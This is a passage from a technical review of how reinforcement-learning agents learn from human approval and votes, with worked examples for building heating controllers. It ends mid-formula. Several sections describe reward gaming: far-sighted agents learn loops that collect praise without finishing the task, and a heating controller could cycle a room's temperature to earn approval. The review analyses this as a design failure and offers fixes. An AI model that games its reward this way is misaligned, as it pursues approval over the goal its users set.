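In the first experiment, 42 people trained agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. A session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or made 300 moves. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Agents with a discount factor of 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents with 0.9 or 1, though the difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been due to chance. At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of approval to disapproval than any of the others.

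Some trainers noticed that praise was not working. Most of those whose agents used a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more disapproval than approval, and one person in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had an effect. But adapting seldom removed the loops. Knox and Stone found a positive circuit in 35 of the 42 learned feedback models (83%), including half of the models from people who had mostly disapproved.

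### Making the task continue

Knox and Stone then removed the penalty for finishing. Whenever the robot reached the goal, the learning algorithm treated this as a move back to the start, so approval from the next trip still counted towards the value of finishing the current one. If A is the start of the corridor, an agent that repeatedly goes to the goal now receives +1 on every step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, four times the total for the loop.

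The change works because, in a task without an end, a trainer's general generosity doesn't affect which policy is best. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). If the task does end, a positive constant favours whichever policy takes longest. A loop can still be the best policy in a continuing task, but only if it earns more than the correct behaviour does over the same time.

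Another 107 people trained agents in the continuing version of the task. Success rates were similar at every discount factor below 1, with the highest at 0.99. Giving more approval was no longer associated with failure. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted agent on human reward.

The far-sighted agents had also learned more about where the goal was. Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached it five times in training and started them from ten cells off the usual route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the goal from all ten cells. They then blocked the usual route near the goal. Nine of the 19 agents found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. A myopic agent has learned which move the trainer likes in each cell, which helps little when that move is blocked. During training, agents with different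 discount factors may also have seen different parts of the maze, so planning may not explain the whole difference in the first test.

### When the agent cannot update every state

With only thirty states, the agent can update every state many times between moves. In a larger task, it has to choose which states to update. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms, including Q-learning, mainly update states close to where the agent is. Knox and Stone built a version of VI-TAMER with this limitation. It simulated routes of 40 moves from the robot's current position and updated only the states along them.

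Local updates undid most of the improvement. In the continuing maze with γ = 0.99, agents with full updates first reached the goal after a median of 70 moves, compared with 250 for agents with local updates. Knox and Stone attribute the difference to the trainers' generosity. All estimates start at zero, and because people mostly approve, the states around the agent soon have positive values. States it hasn't updated stay at zero, so the agent stays in the area it knows and away from the goal. The trainer then has no chance to approve of anything there.

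Programmers often deal with this kind of problem by starting with high estimates, which make unfamiliar states attractive. But an agent that explores everything will keep doing things the trainer has already criticised, and will seem unable to learn. Knox and Stone suggested starting with a moderate estimate instead, such as the average reward, but did not test it.

In another experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. A trainer could otherwise avoid positive circuits by disapproving of everything, so that the agent ends the episode as soon as it can, but with the pit there such an agent would jump in. Full updates in a continuing task again gave the best results. But when the task ended at the goal or the pit, agents with local updates were more likely to reach the goal ten times than agents with full updates. Knox and Stone suspect that local updates,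 which plan less well, often failed to find the positive circuits. If so, better planning made the agent worse at the task because it was maximising the wrong quantity.

They recommend myopic learning for current applications and far-sighted learning as a research goal. Neither suits heating very well. Heating has no goal state, so a far-sighted controller cannot gain by avoiding one, but a building has far more than 30 states, which makes local updates hard to avoid without a good model. A building's slow response is a problem for myopic control.

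### Approval as evidence about the right action

Griffith and colleagues avoid adding up approval. Their algorithm, Advise, only counts how often a person has labeled an action "right" or "wrong" in a given state. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels, and let C be the probability that a label is correct. The probability that the action is optimal is then

$$P(\text{optimal}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

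If a person is right 80% of the time and has approved of an action twice, this gives

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

Each further approval multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 in this case. One approval makes the odds 4 to 1, two make them 16 to 1 (94%) and three make them 64 to 1. Only the difference between the number of approvals and disapprovals counts, so five approvals and three disapprovals also give 94%. With a person who is right 55% of the time, two net approvals raise the probability to only 60%, and it takes 14 to reach 94%.

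This formula considers each action separately and starts from even odds. To choose between actions, Griffith and colleagues assume that each state has exactly one optimal action. The probability of taking action a is then proportional to

$$C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}$$

A "wrong" label for one action now makes all the others more likely. With two possible actions, two approvals of one action still give it a 94% probability. With three actions, the odds are 16 to 1 to 1, and the approved action's probability falls to 89%.

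Advise thus includes an explicit estimate of how reliable the person is, which TAMER lacks. But the calculation assumes that the person knows the right action and that mistakes are independent slips, like pressing the wrong key. Many mistakes don't fit this assumption. Suppose an occupant who likes a room at 25 °C approves every time the controller heats it that far. After ten votes, Advise calculates odds of about a million to one that heating is right. The votes confirm what this occupant likes, but they are not evidence of whether heating is right for anyone else in the room.

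### Approval as a comparison with current behaviour

TAMER and Advise both assume that a person's judgment of an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green cells. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.

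The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they would rate and showed examples. The dog then behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (strong praise). The researchers compared ratings of the first step in the third round to see how people judged the same action by dogs with different histories.

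| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. The ratings for the previously bad dog differed significantly from those for the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

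Reinforcement learning already has a quantity for this kind of judgment, called the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here π is the agent's current policy, Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π, and V^π(s) is the expected return from following π from state s onward. Suppose that on a cold morning, leaving the heater off is worth 0, half power is worth 1 and full power is worth 2. If the controller nearly always leaves the heater off, half power has an advantage of about 1 − 0 = +1 and deserves praise. If it nearly always uses full power, half power has an advantage of about 1 − 2 = −1 and deserves criticism.

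The results of the dog experiment only partly fit this formula. A dog that repeats its usual detour is doing as well as before, so the advantage of its first step is zero. But participants gave this dog the lowest average rating, perhaps because they wanted to see progress. The results are good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's current policy, but they don't establish that people report the advantage.

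MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), on the advantage. In an actor-critic algorithm, one component chooses actions and another calculates whether each result was better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the second component with a person. The agent chooses actions at random with probabilities π(s, a), which depend on adjustable numbers θ, and after feedback f it changes them by

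$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The gradient ∇π points in the direction that makes the action more likely, so approval raises its probability and disapproval lowers it. Suppose a softmax policy, a common kind, starts with two equally likely actions and uses a step size of 1. One approval raises the chosen action's probability from 50% to 73%, and a second raises it to 82%. One disapproval then lowers it to 77%.

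If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this rule converges to a policy that no small change can improve. A person would have to know the agent's policy to meet that condition exactly. A trainer can estimate the policy by watching the agent, but an office worker who rarely notices what the heating does has much less information for an estimate.

COACH also accounts for fading praise. As the agent comes to choose the best action every time, the advantage of that action approaches zero, and so should the trainer's feedback. When the feedback stops, the policy stays the same. TAMER also keeps its policy unchanged when the trainer is silent, but weak praise can turn it away from the praised action. Suppose it predicts feedback of 2.2 for one action and 2 for another, and the trainer gives the first a mild +1. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction for the first action drops to 1.96,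 and the agent switches to the second.

The researchers reproduced this mistake on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but a single reward for staying made it move forward. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

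They also taught the robot five behaviours with each algorithm. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones, such as following the ball, but failed at the other two, which combined earlier lessons. In one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave one large reward for the whole sequence. TAMER credited only actions from the last 0.8 seconds, while COACH let the trainer choose how far back a reward applied. With COACH's short setting, an action's credit halved about every 0.45 seconds, and with its long setting about every four minutes.

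The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the strategies that COACH is designed for. The robot trials therefore demonstrate what those strategies make possible, but they are not a fair comparison of the algorithms.

Treating this kind of feedback as reward is also risky. Suppose an occupant gives +1 when the controller warms a cold room, −0.5 when it lets the room cool, and nothing while the room stays comfortable. A far-sighted controller that maximizes this feedback would do best to repeatedly let the room cool and warm it again. The task has no end, so the repair that worked in the maze would not remove this positive circuit.

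### Combining human signals with a coded reward

Under any of these readings, the controller accounts for the energy bill only if the person giving feedback does. A building controller therefore needs a coded reward and a rule for combining it with the human feedback. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) compared eight such rules under the name TAMER+RL. A person first trains a TAMER agent, and the finished model Ĥ then guides a second agent that learns from the coded reward.

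They describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed. In their framework, coded reward carries little information but is flawless by definition, because it alone determines which policy is optimal. They therefore wanted the human influence to fade as the agent gained experience. In the table below, Q is the agent's estimate of coded reward, β is a weight that the designer can shrink over time, and c is a constant.

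| Rule | How the agent uses Ĥ | Is the best policy under the coded reward still the best? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βĤ to the reward | Not necessarily, until β has faded |
| Potential-based shaping | Adds c[φ(s′) − φ(s)] to the reward, with φ(s) = maxₐ Ĥ(s, a) | Yes, even if c never fades |
| Q augmentation | Adds cĤ to Q when choosing and when learning | Yes, if the agent stores a separate value for each state and action |
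| Action biasing | Adds βĤ to Q only when choosing | Yes, but the agent may not follow it until β has faded |
| Control sharing | Takes TAMER's action with probability β | Yes, but the agent may not follow it until β has faded |
| Starting values | Trains Q to match cĤ before learning begins | Yes |
| Extra feature | Gives Q the value of Ĥ as an additional input | Yes |
| Extra action | Adds "do what TAMER would do" to the options | Yes |

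A "yes" means that the rule keeps the right target, though the agent still has to explore enough to find it.

Q augmentation is safe because the agent uses the sum Q + cĤ everywhere, so the sum itself follows the ordinary learning rule. Human feedback only sets the sum's initial values, which experience gradually corrects.

Potential-based shaping relies on a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and colleagues. As Knox and Stone summarise it, a fixed addition to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies only if it is the difference between the values that a function φ gives to two states. Such additions cancel out around any loop. If φ is 0 in cell A of the corridor and 1 in cell B, a step forward adds 1 and a step back subtracts 1, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. With a discount factor, γ multiplies the value of the later state.

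The guarantee was of little practical use in Knox and Stone's experiments, because potential-based shaping affected learning less than any other rule. Converting Ĥ into one number per state discards the trainer's comparison of the available actions. Knox and Stone conclude that human feedback may contain little information about which states are better, though people who had trained a TAMER agent may also have adapted to a system that ignores such information.

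The 2010 experiments used Mountain Car and feedback models from two people, one a typical trainer and the other the best of 19. Action biasing led to the most reward over 500 episodes, followed by control sharing. The rules that added a feature or an action did worst. In Knox and Stone's 2012 experiments, which added the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, action biasing and control sharing again did best. Reward shaping made no significant difference to the pole task, even with its best setting. Rules worked better the more directly they guided the agent's choices and the less they interfered with what it learned from the coded reward.

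In 2012 they also let the trainer step in at any time while the agent was learning. The agent keeps a number between 0 and 1 for each feature of the situation, which rises when the person gives training while that feature is active and decays otherwise. If **e** is the list of these numbers and **f** describes the current situation, with every feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weight of human feedback is

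$$\beta = c_s\,\frac{\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{f}}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where the constant c_s sets the maximum. A complaint about cold mornings would thus affect other cold mornings strongly and warm afternoons hardly at all. Agents trained this way outperformed agents without human help in both tasks, but Knox had time for only three runs per condition, too few for a statistical test.

### Unreliable trainers and conflicting goals

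Advise uses a form of Q-learning to estimate from the coded reward how likely each action is to be optimal, then multiplies these probabilities by the ones from human labels. If the coded reward favours action B over A by 70% to 30%, and two approvals favour A by 94% to 6%, the agent chooses A with a probability of about 87%.

Griffith and colleagues compared this with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They used a program in place of a human teacher, so they could control how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was right. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the performance of an agent without feedback and 1 is the maximum.

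With correct feedback on every move, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while action biasing, the best alternative, scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher was right only 55% of the time, Advise did about as well in Pac-Man as an agent without feedback, while action biasing fell to −0.33 and control sharing to −2.87. When the teacher commented on half the moves and was right 80% of the time, action biasing did better than Advise in Pac-Man but worse in Frogger.

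The comparison favoured Advise in two ways. The researchers gave it the teacher's true accuracy, whereas the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. The simulated teacher's errors were also independent, as Advise assumes. When the researchers set Advise's estimate of accuracy to 55% for a teacher who was right 80% of the time, Advise lost most of its benefit.

Multiplication makes sense if the person's feedback and the coded reward are both evidence about the same best action. But an occupant's votes for more heat and a reward that penalizes electricity use may reflect different goals. Advise would treat their disagreement as noise and assign a higher probability to the occupant's choice being best with every vote, regardless of what the heating costs.

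Rules that let human influence fade have the opposite problem. Suppose the designer of the heating controller had priced a cold hour at 20 cents instead of 3 dollars. Heating at 5 a.m. is then worth −0.30 + 0.9 × 0.20 = −0.12 under the coded reward, and leaving the heater off is worth 0. The occupant approves of early heating, so Ĥ is 1 for heating and 0 for staying off. With action biasing and β = 0.5, heating scores 0.38 and the controller heats the room. If β shrinks by 2% a day, it falls below 0.12 after 71 days. The controller then stops heating at 5 a.m., and the occupant wakes up to a cold room again.

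Preserving the optimal policy is useful only when the coded reward is right, and the weight it gives to discomfort may be a guess. Occupants' feedback can permanently correct the reward only by changing the objective itself, either through a βĤ term that never fades or through a new weight on discomfort. A controller that plans ahead may then find ways to earn approval without keeping anyone comfortable.

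## Experiments with people training agents and robots

All of these rules depend on people being able to give useful feedback. Knox and Stone tested this in 2009 by asking nine people to train Tetris agents and 19 to train Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task did not know how to program. The researchers read instructions to all the trainers but did not tell them how the agents learned or which features of the game the agents used.

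### Tetris and Mountain Car

Each Tetris trainer practised on two agents and then trained a third from scratch. Knox and Stone reported results only for these third agents, which cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. They compared this with published results for agents that learned without a trainer.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best average |
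|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | No learning until game 100 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | No learning until game 500 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | No learning until game 500 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the TAMER agents. Both the genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method test many complete policies and build new ones from the best, which takes many games. Methods that update after every move, as TAMER does, did much worse. Knox and Stone's own attempts with Sarsa(λ) cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games.

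The figure of three games covers only the agent's experience, since each person had already trained two other agents. The average is also taken over only nine agents, so a single agent can change it a lot. One of them later cleared 809 lines in a single game, which alone added about 90 lines to the group's average for that game.

In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone ran the competing algorithm, Sarsa, themselves and gave it the same type of model as TAMER. They tuned one Sarsa agent to perform as well as possible over three attempts at the hill and another over 20, adjusting one setting at a time for at least 50 rounds. Each person trained three TAMER agents for 20 attempts each, with the first agent as practice. On average, the TAMER agents reached the top faster than the Sarsa agent tuned for three attempts throughout. They were also faster than the one tuned for 20 during the first five attempts,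 and about equal to it afterward.

Results varied considerably between trainers. Agents trained by the best five people consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt agent. Knox and Stone chose these groups by their results, so luck probably accounts for some of the gap. Technical background doesn't seem to explain the gap. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other 15 or slightly better, although four people are too few to rule out a difference.

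Knox and Stone concluded that human training gives good results after very few trials, but that well-tuned algorithms without a trainer do better after many more. Learning quickly matters for heating because a controller can't be trained over hundreds of winters.

### Learning from screen images

TAMER's linear model depends on a programmer to choose useful features, such as the heights of the columns in Tetris. It can't learn much from raw images, because the brightness of a single pixel means little by itself. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The player moves up or down to choose a position, releases the ball, and can curve it once on its way to the pins. The agent received the two latest screen images, or 51,200 numbers, and acted about 20 times a second.

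A 15-minute session produces roughly 1,000 feedback signals, which is very few for training a network to interpret images. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the image-processing part in advance, using screens from randomly played games. It learned to compress each pair of images into 100 numbers from which another network could reconstruct them. The trainer's feedback then trained only a small network that predicted approval from those 100 numbers. The agent also stored every signal and learned again from a sample of them every ten steps.

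This reuse lets the agent learn more from scarce feedback, but it loses TAMER's emphasis on recent signals because the agent keeps sampling from the whole session. That may do little harm in a 15-minute session, but a building controller that did the same would still be learning in July from votes cast in January.

Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. After seven minutes of training, the agents' average score was higher than the trainers' own, and by the end it was also higher than a professional game tester's average. Six of the nine agents outplayed their trainers, and the other three did about as well as theirs.

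Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images, but those agents did not learn a useful policy. Two leading reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time also failed to learn one within 15 minutes. Even after days of training, such algorithms scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270. These comparisons are now dated, but the experiment is still good evidence that people can teach a skill they are not very good at by judging the agent's attempts.

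### Delayed, missing and misread feedback

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) studied human feedback that arrives late, is often missing and eventually stops. Their agent uses Knox and Stone's action biasing, with one neural network for the coded reward and another for the human feedback. The two networks start with equal weight, but the weight of the human feedback shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves after about 6,900 steps.

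Most of the tests used a program in place of a person. In an 8 × 8 maze, the program gave positive feedback for moves that brought the agent closer to the goal and negative feedback for all others. It ignored walls when measuring distance, so it could give negative feedback for a necessary detour. In the tests with delay, 30% of the feedback came immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. The researchers varied how often the program gave feedback and averaged the results over 30 runs.

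Adding the feedback directly to the coded reward helped when there was no delay, but a delay of only one or two steps removed the benefit. Less frequent feedback slowed every method and hurt Deep TAMER most, because it learned from feedback alone. When the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the coded reward. DQN-TAMER was the most robust method in these tests, but only because the coded reward described the task correctly.

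Arakawa and colleagues used a real person only in a demonstration with a small robot car in a physical maze. A camera watched the person's face, and a recognition program counted happiness as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. The program misread about 15% of the expressions. The researchers reported that the car still learned well, but they did not compare it with a car trained another way.

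A much larger study suggests that facial expressions are harder to use as feedback than the demonstration implies. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) asked 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam to train TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario. The agents learned only from key presses, but cameras recorded the trainers' faces. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also train the agent, and showed some a leaderboard with the scores of relatives or friends training in the same room.

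A neural network then predicted from two seconds of video whether a key press was positive or negative. It was right 66% of the time for visitors who had neither the extra instruction nor the leaderboard and 78% of the time for those who had both, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the researchers retrained the agents with the network's predictions in place of the key presses, the agents in the group with both scored around 10 points, compared with about 20 when every signal had the correct sign. In the other groups, the agents did only slightly better than with random feedback.

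Even this test was easier than practical use would be, because the network only assessed faces at moments when the person had pressed a key. It never had to distinguish reactions to the game from unrelated expressions. A system using a camera in an office would have to work out whether a frown was about the temperature or something else, such as an email.

### Robots and artificial limbs

In some physical tasks, the person who gives the feedback is also affected by the result. Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), trained a controller for a simulated upper-arm prosthesis that moves in response to electrical signals from muscles. They showed that a person could train it with occasional rewards and without detailed technical knowledge of the task. Unlike TAMER, the controller was designed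 to maximise accumulated human reward and did not build a model of the person's feedback.

*Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) extended the approach to a person who operates a robot while giving it feedback. *Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards* (Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) applied human reward to systems that move a paralysed arm by stimulating its nerves and muscles. Arms differ so much from person to person that no existing controller could adapt to them efficiently. Buildings and their occupants also vary, which is one reason to let a controller learn after installation.

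In 2013, Knox and colleagues applied TAMER to a physical robot, Nexi, and tested how many behaviours one person could teach it. The robot's only input was the distance and direction of an object the trainer carried. It could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for approval and another for disapproval.

The robot predicted feedback by averaging the signals for the same action in similar situations. As it collected more examples, it averaged over more of them, which reduced the effect of a mistaken button press. The robot also reduced the influence of less similar situations, so that a few early disapprovals wouldn't make it avoid an action everywhere.

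Knox taught Nexi five behaviours without changing the algorithm. The robot learned to approach the object, to stop about 60 cm away from it, to turn its back on it, and to retreat when the object came up behind it. It also learned to turn from side to side in a "tantrum" whenever the object was not in front of it. Learning to approach the object took 27.3 minutes of active training in a 38.5-minute session. Different feedback can therefore produce different behaviour on a real machine. But Knox had designed the system and was the only trainer, so the study doesn't show how easily other people could train the robot.

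### Continuous ratings and absent trainers

More recently, researchers have collected much more feedback per minute and have tried to make it useful after the trainer leaves. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked trainers to hover a mouse pointer over a rating window instead of pressing keys. The pointer's position gives a value from −1 to 1 for every decision the agent makes. To allow for reaction time, the researchers shifted all ratings back by two seconds in one game and one second in the other two.

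They tested this with 50 adults who had no experience with the games or the algorithms and were paid $20 per session. One game was a modified version of Bowling. The other two took place in a maze that the agent could see only in part. In one it had to find a treasure, and in the other it had to catch a moving opponent. It received +10 for success and −1 for every step.

GUIDE adds the human rating to the game's own reward and uses a discount factor of 0.99. Knox and Stone warned against both choices, because an agent that gives heavy weight to future rewards may learn to collect praise instead of finishing the task. The maze games avoid this problem because no rating can exceed 1 and each step carries a penalty of 1, so an agent can't increase its total reward by repeating a loop. Using GUIDE in a task without such a penalty would remove this protection.

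After ten minutes of live feedback, the agents trained for another ten minutes without the trainer. A second neural network, which had learned to predict the trainer's ratings during the live feedback, supplied the ratings instead. In the maze games, GUIDE achieved success rates up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm without human help. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

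GUIDE learned from the game's reward as well as human feedback, while Deep TAMER had only the human feedback, so the second comparison doesn't establish that continuous ratings are better than key presses. The results also don't show how much of the benefit came from the live ratings in the first ten minutes and how much from the predicted ratings in the second ten.

Human feedback helped very little in the GUIDE version of Bowling, where the agent makes one decision per roll and gets its score straight afterwards. This seems to conflict with the Deep TAMER experiment, but that used the original Atari game, in which the agent makes many small moves before it gets a score for the pins it hit. Human feedback appears to help most when the coded reward comes long after the decisions that earned it. Heating has this kind of delay, but an occupant has to wait for the room to warm up before judging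 a decision, while a Bowling trainer can judge the aim before the ball arrives.

Zhang and colleagues also gave all 50 people six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes. People with higher scores tended to train better agents. This is a drawback for a method meant for the general public, and it suggests that the gap between trainers in 2009 was not due only to luck.

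Ji and Chen tried to reduce this gap by applying their five-second windows to the same 50 recordings. Each window contains ten ratings and therefore 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. The researchers then fit a reward model r that predicts how likely the person is to prefer moment A to moment B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

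This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance of preferring A is 73%.

Suppose a trainer initially rates heading for a doorway at 0.6 and standing still at 0.2. Later the trainer becomes stricter and rates the same two behaviours at 0.1 and −0.3. A model fitted to the raw numbers would learn that standing still early in the session was better than heading for the doorway later. Comparisons made within each window agree, because the trainer rates the doorway higher in both.

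With feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on the tests, this method beat GUIDE's rating model in all three games. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. Comparing ratings corrects for drift in a trainer's standards but not for careless ratings.

Ji and Chen therefore combined the 50 people's models by vote on each pair, recorded how strongly the models agreed, and trained a new model on the result. This gave the best overall results, whether they used the top 15 people or all 50. In both maze games, the agents outperformed agents trained with a detailed reward written by experts. Training a single model on everyone's comparisons worked less well in the maze games, apparently because people had labelled similar moments differently.

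Voting works here because all 50 trainers wanted the agent to find the treasure, so most of their disagreements were probably mistakes that averaging could remove. Two office workers who disagree about the temperature may both be reporting their own comfort accurately, in which case there is no mistake for averaging to remove.

### Feedback that gives a direction

In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) replaced approval and disapproval with directional feedback, such as "more to the left". Their system learns to predict these corrections and applies them to the actions an agent proposes. An occupant's "too hot" is closer to this kind of feedback than to approval or disapproval.

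Agents needed about five times as many approval labels as directional ones to learn equally fast in a billiards simulation, and almost ten times as many in a task where a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal. The labels in these comparisons came from a program that always had access to the right direction. The researchers then gave 500 labels themselves, which took less than 40 minutes. For each action, they chose only whether it was right or should turn clockwise or anticlockwise. The resulting policy guided a real robot through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

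Directional feedback also helped correct an existing policy. When the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%. After 500 labels, the success rate recovered to 82%. But corrections did not help when they moved the robot to a very different environment. With large corrections allowed, success fell from 68% to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%.

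If this carries over to buildings, votes may be more useful for adjusting a controller that already works reasonably well than for fixing one that doesn't fit the building. An occupant's direction is also less precise than a robot trainer's, because it refers to the room and not to the controller's action.

### What laboratory trainers have in common

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers explained the task and what counted as success. Many also let people practise. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated recorded clips and could practise on as many as they liked. The researchers made the clips 200 steps long because 50 were too few to judge the agent's behaviour. By contrast, an occupant who votes on the temperature seldom gets any training and may have been in the room for only a few minutes.

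Trainers don't need practice, since the GUIDE participants and the museum visitors had none. But Li and colleagues excluded 63 of their 561 visitors from the analysis. About 50 of them had misunderstood the instructions, given random feedback after getting stuck, or interrupted relatives who were training their own agents. When people train a building controller, no researcher is there to remove such signals.

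The museum visitors who trained the agent also had little else to do, but within 15 minutes they were giving far less feedback than they had early in the session. Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Knox and others deliberately made an agent perform worse whenever its trainer's feedback declined. The trainers gave more feedback, but the agents ended up performing worse.

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put people in a situation closer to a building occupant's by giving them another job to do besides giving feedback. In virtual reality, participants sorted crates while a robot carried the crates around the workshop. They could also give a thumbs up or down on whether the robot was keeping enough distance. Twenty-one people were asked for feedback after every third delivered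 crate, and another 23 gave it whenever they chose.

People who were prompted for ratings gave about nine on average, 93% of them positive, while those who chose when to rate gave about five, 78% of them positive. The unprompted ratings agreed better with how safe people later said they had felt. The prompts may have encouraged favourable answers because they appeared just after a successful delivery. The researchers also excluded four of the 48 participants because they gave no feedback, so the comparison can't show what silence meant. No robot learned from the ratings, so it is unclear whether fewer but more informative ratings would have trained a better one.

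In the same work, Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of robots learning from human feedback while working with people. Most had fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones did not recruit people typical of the robots' intended users.

Laboratory trainers also usually share the researchers' goal, but the museum visitors did not always. Once Mario could run to the right and finish a level, which earned 100 points, many visitors began to teach him other things, such as picking up mushrooms. Mushrooms earned nothing, and the agents had to unlearn some of their running, so their scores fell. The visitors may still have been teaching exactly what they wanted. Similarly, a building's energy bill could rise if its occupants taught the controller to keep them warm.

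## Simulated buildings: votes and overrides as part of the objective

The designer of a heating controller has to decide how it should use occupants' votes. A "too hot" vote can lower the setpoint directly, or lower the target temperature the controller uses when balancing comfort against energy use. It can also count as a penalty in a learning agent's reward, or help train a model of the occupant's preferences. The same votes can lead to different temperatures depending on this choice. Several research groups have tested such controllers in simulated buildings with simulated occupants.

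### Four votes in one room

In this example, an office has one occupant, an electric heater and a setpoint of 22 °C. On a sunny winter day, the occupant votes "too cold" in the morning, at a room temperature of 21 °C, and "too hot" three times in the afternoon, at 23, 23.5 and 24 °C. The variable v is +1 for a "too hot" vote and −1 for "too cold". The controller collects the votes and processes them overnight. All the constants below are made up for illustration.

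The simplest rule moves the setpoint S by a fixed step k for each vote:

$$S \leftarrow S - k\sum_i v_i$$

With k = 0.25 °C, the new setpoint is 22 − 0.25 × (3 − 1) = 21.5 °C. Purdon, Kusy and colleagues proposed controlling heating and cooling with votes sent from occupants' phones in *Model-free HVAC control using occupant feedback*. Real buildings have used several rules for tallying such votes. A rule like this needs no model of the room or the person and takes effect immediately, but it ignores how warm the room was when the occupant voted. The sun had heated this room above the setpoint, so the heater was already off when the occupant felt too hot. A lower setpoint will do little to cool the room in the afternoons and will make the mornings colder.

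The votes can instead move the comfort target T* inside the controller's objective. Suppose the controller holds the temperature T that minimises an hourly cost:

$$J(T) = c\,T + w\,(T - T^*)^2, \qquad T^* \leftarrow T^* - k\sum_i v_i$$

Here c is the cost of keeping the room one degree warmer for an hour, and w is the price of discomfort. The total cost is lowest where its slope, c + 2w(T − T*), is zero, which gives T = T* − c/(2w). If c is 3 cents and w is 3 cents per squared degree, the controller holds the room half a degree below the target. Before the votes, it estimates that the occupant wants 22 °C and aims for 21.5 °C. The votes lower that estimate to 21.5 °C, so it aims for 21 °C. If the price of electricity then doubles, the estimate stays the same but the controller aims for 20.5 °C.

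The default reward in *SINERGYM* (2024), a software testbed for training building controllers, also penalises power consumption and temperatures outside a comfort range. The designer chooses the limits of the range and the weight of each penalty. Votes could shift those limits in the same way as the target above.

A third option is to charge a learning agent for every complaint:

$$r_t = -e_t - \lambda\, n_t$$

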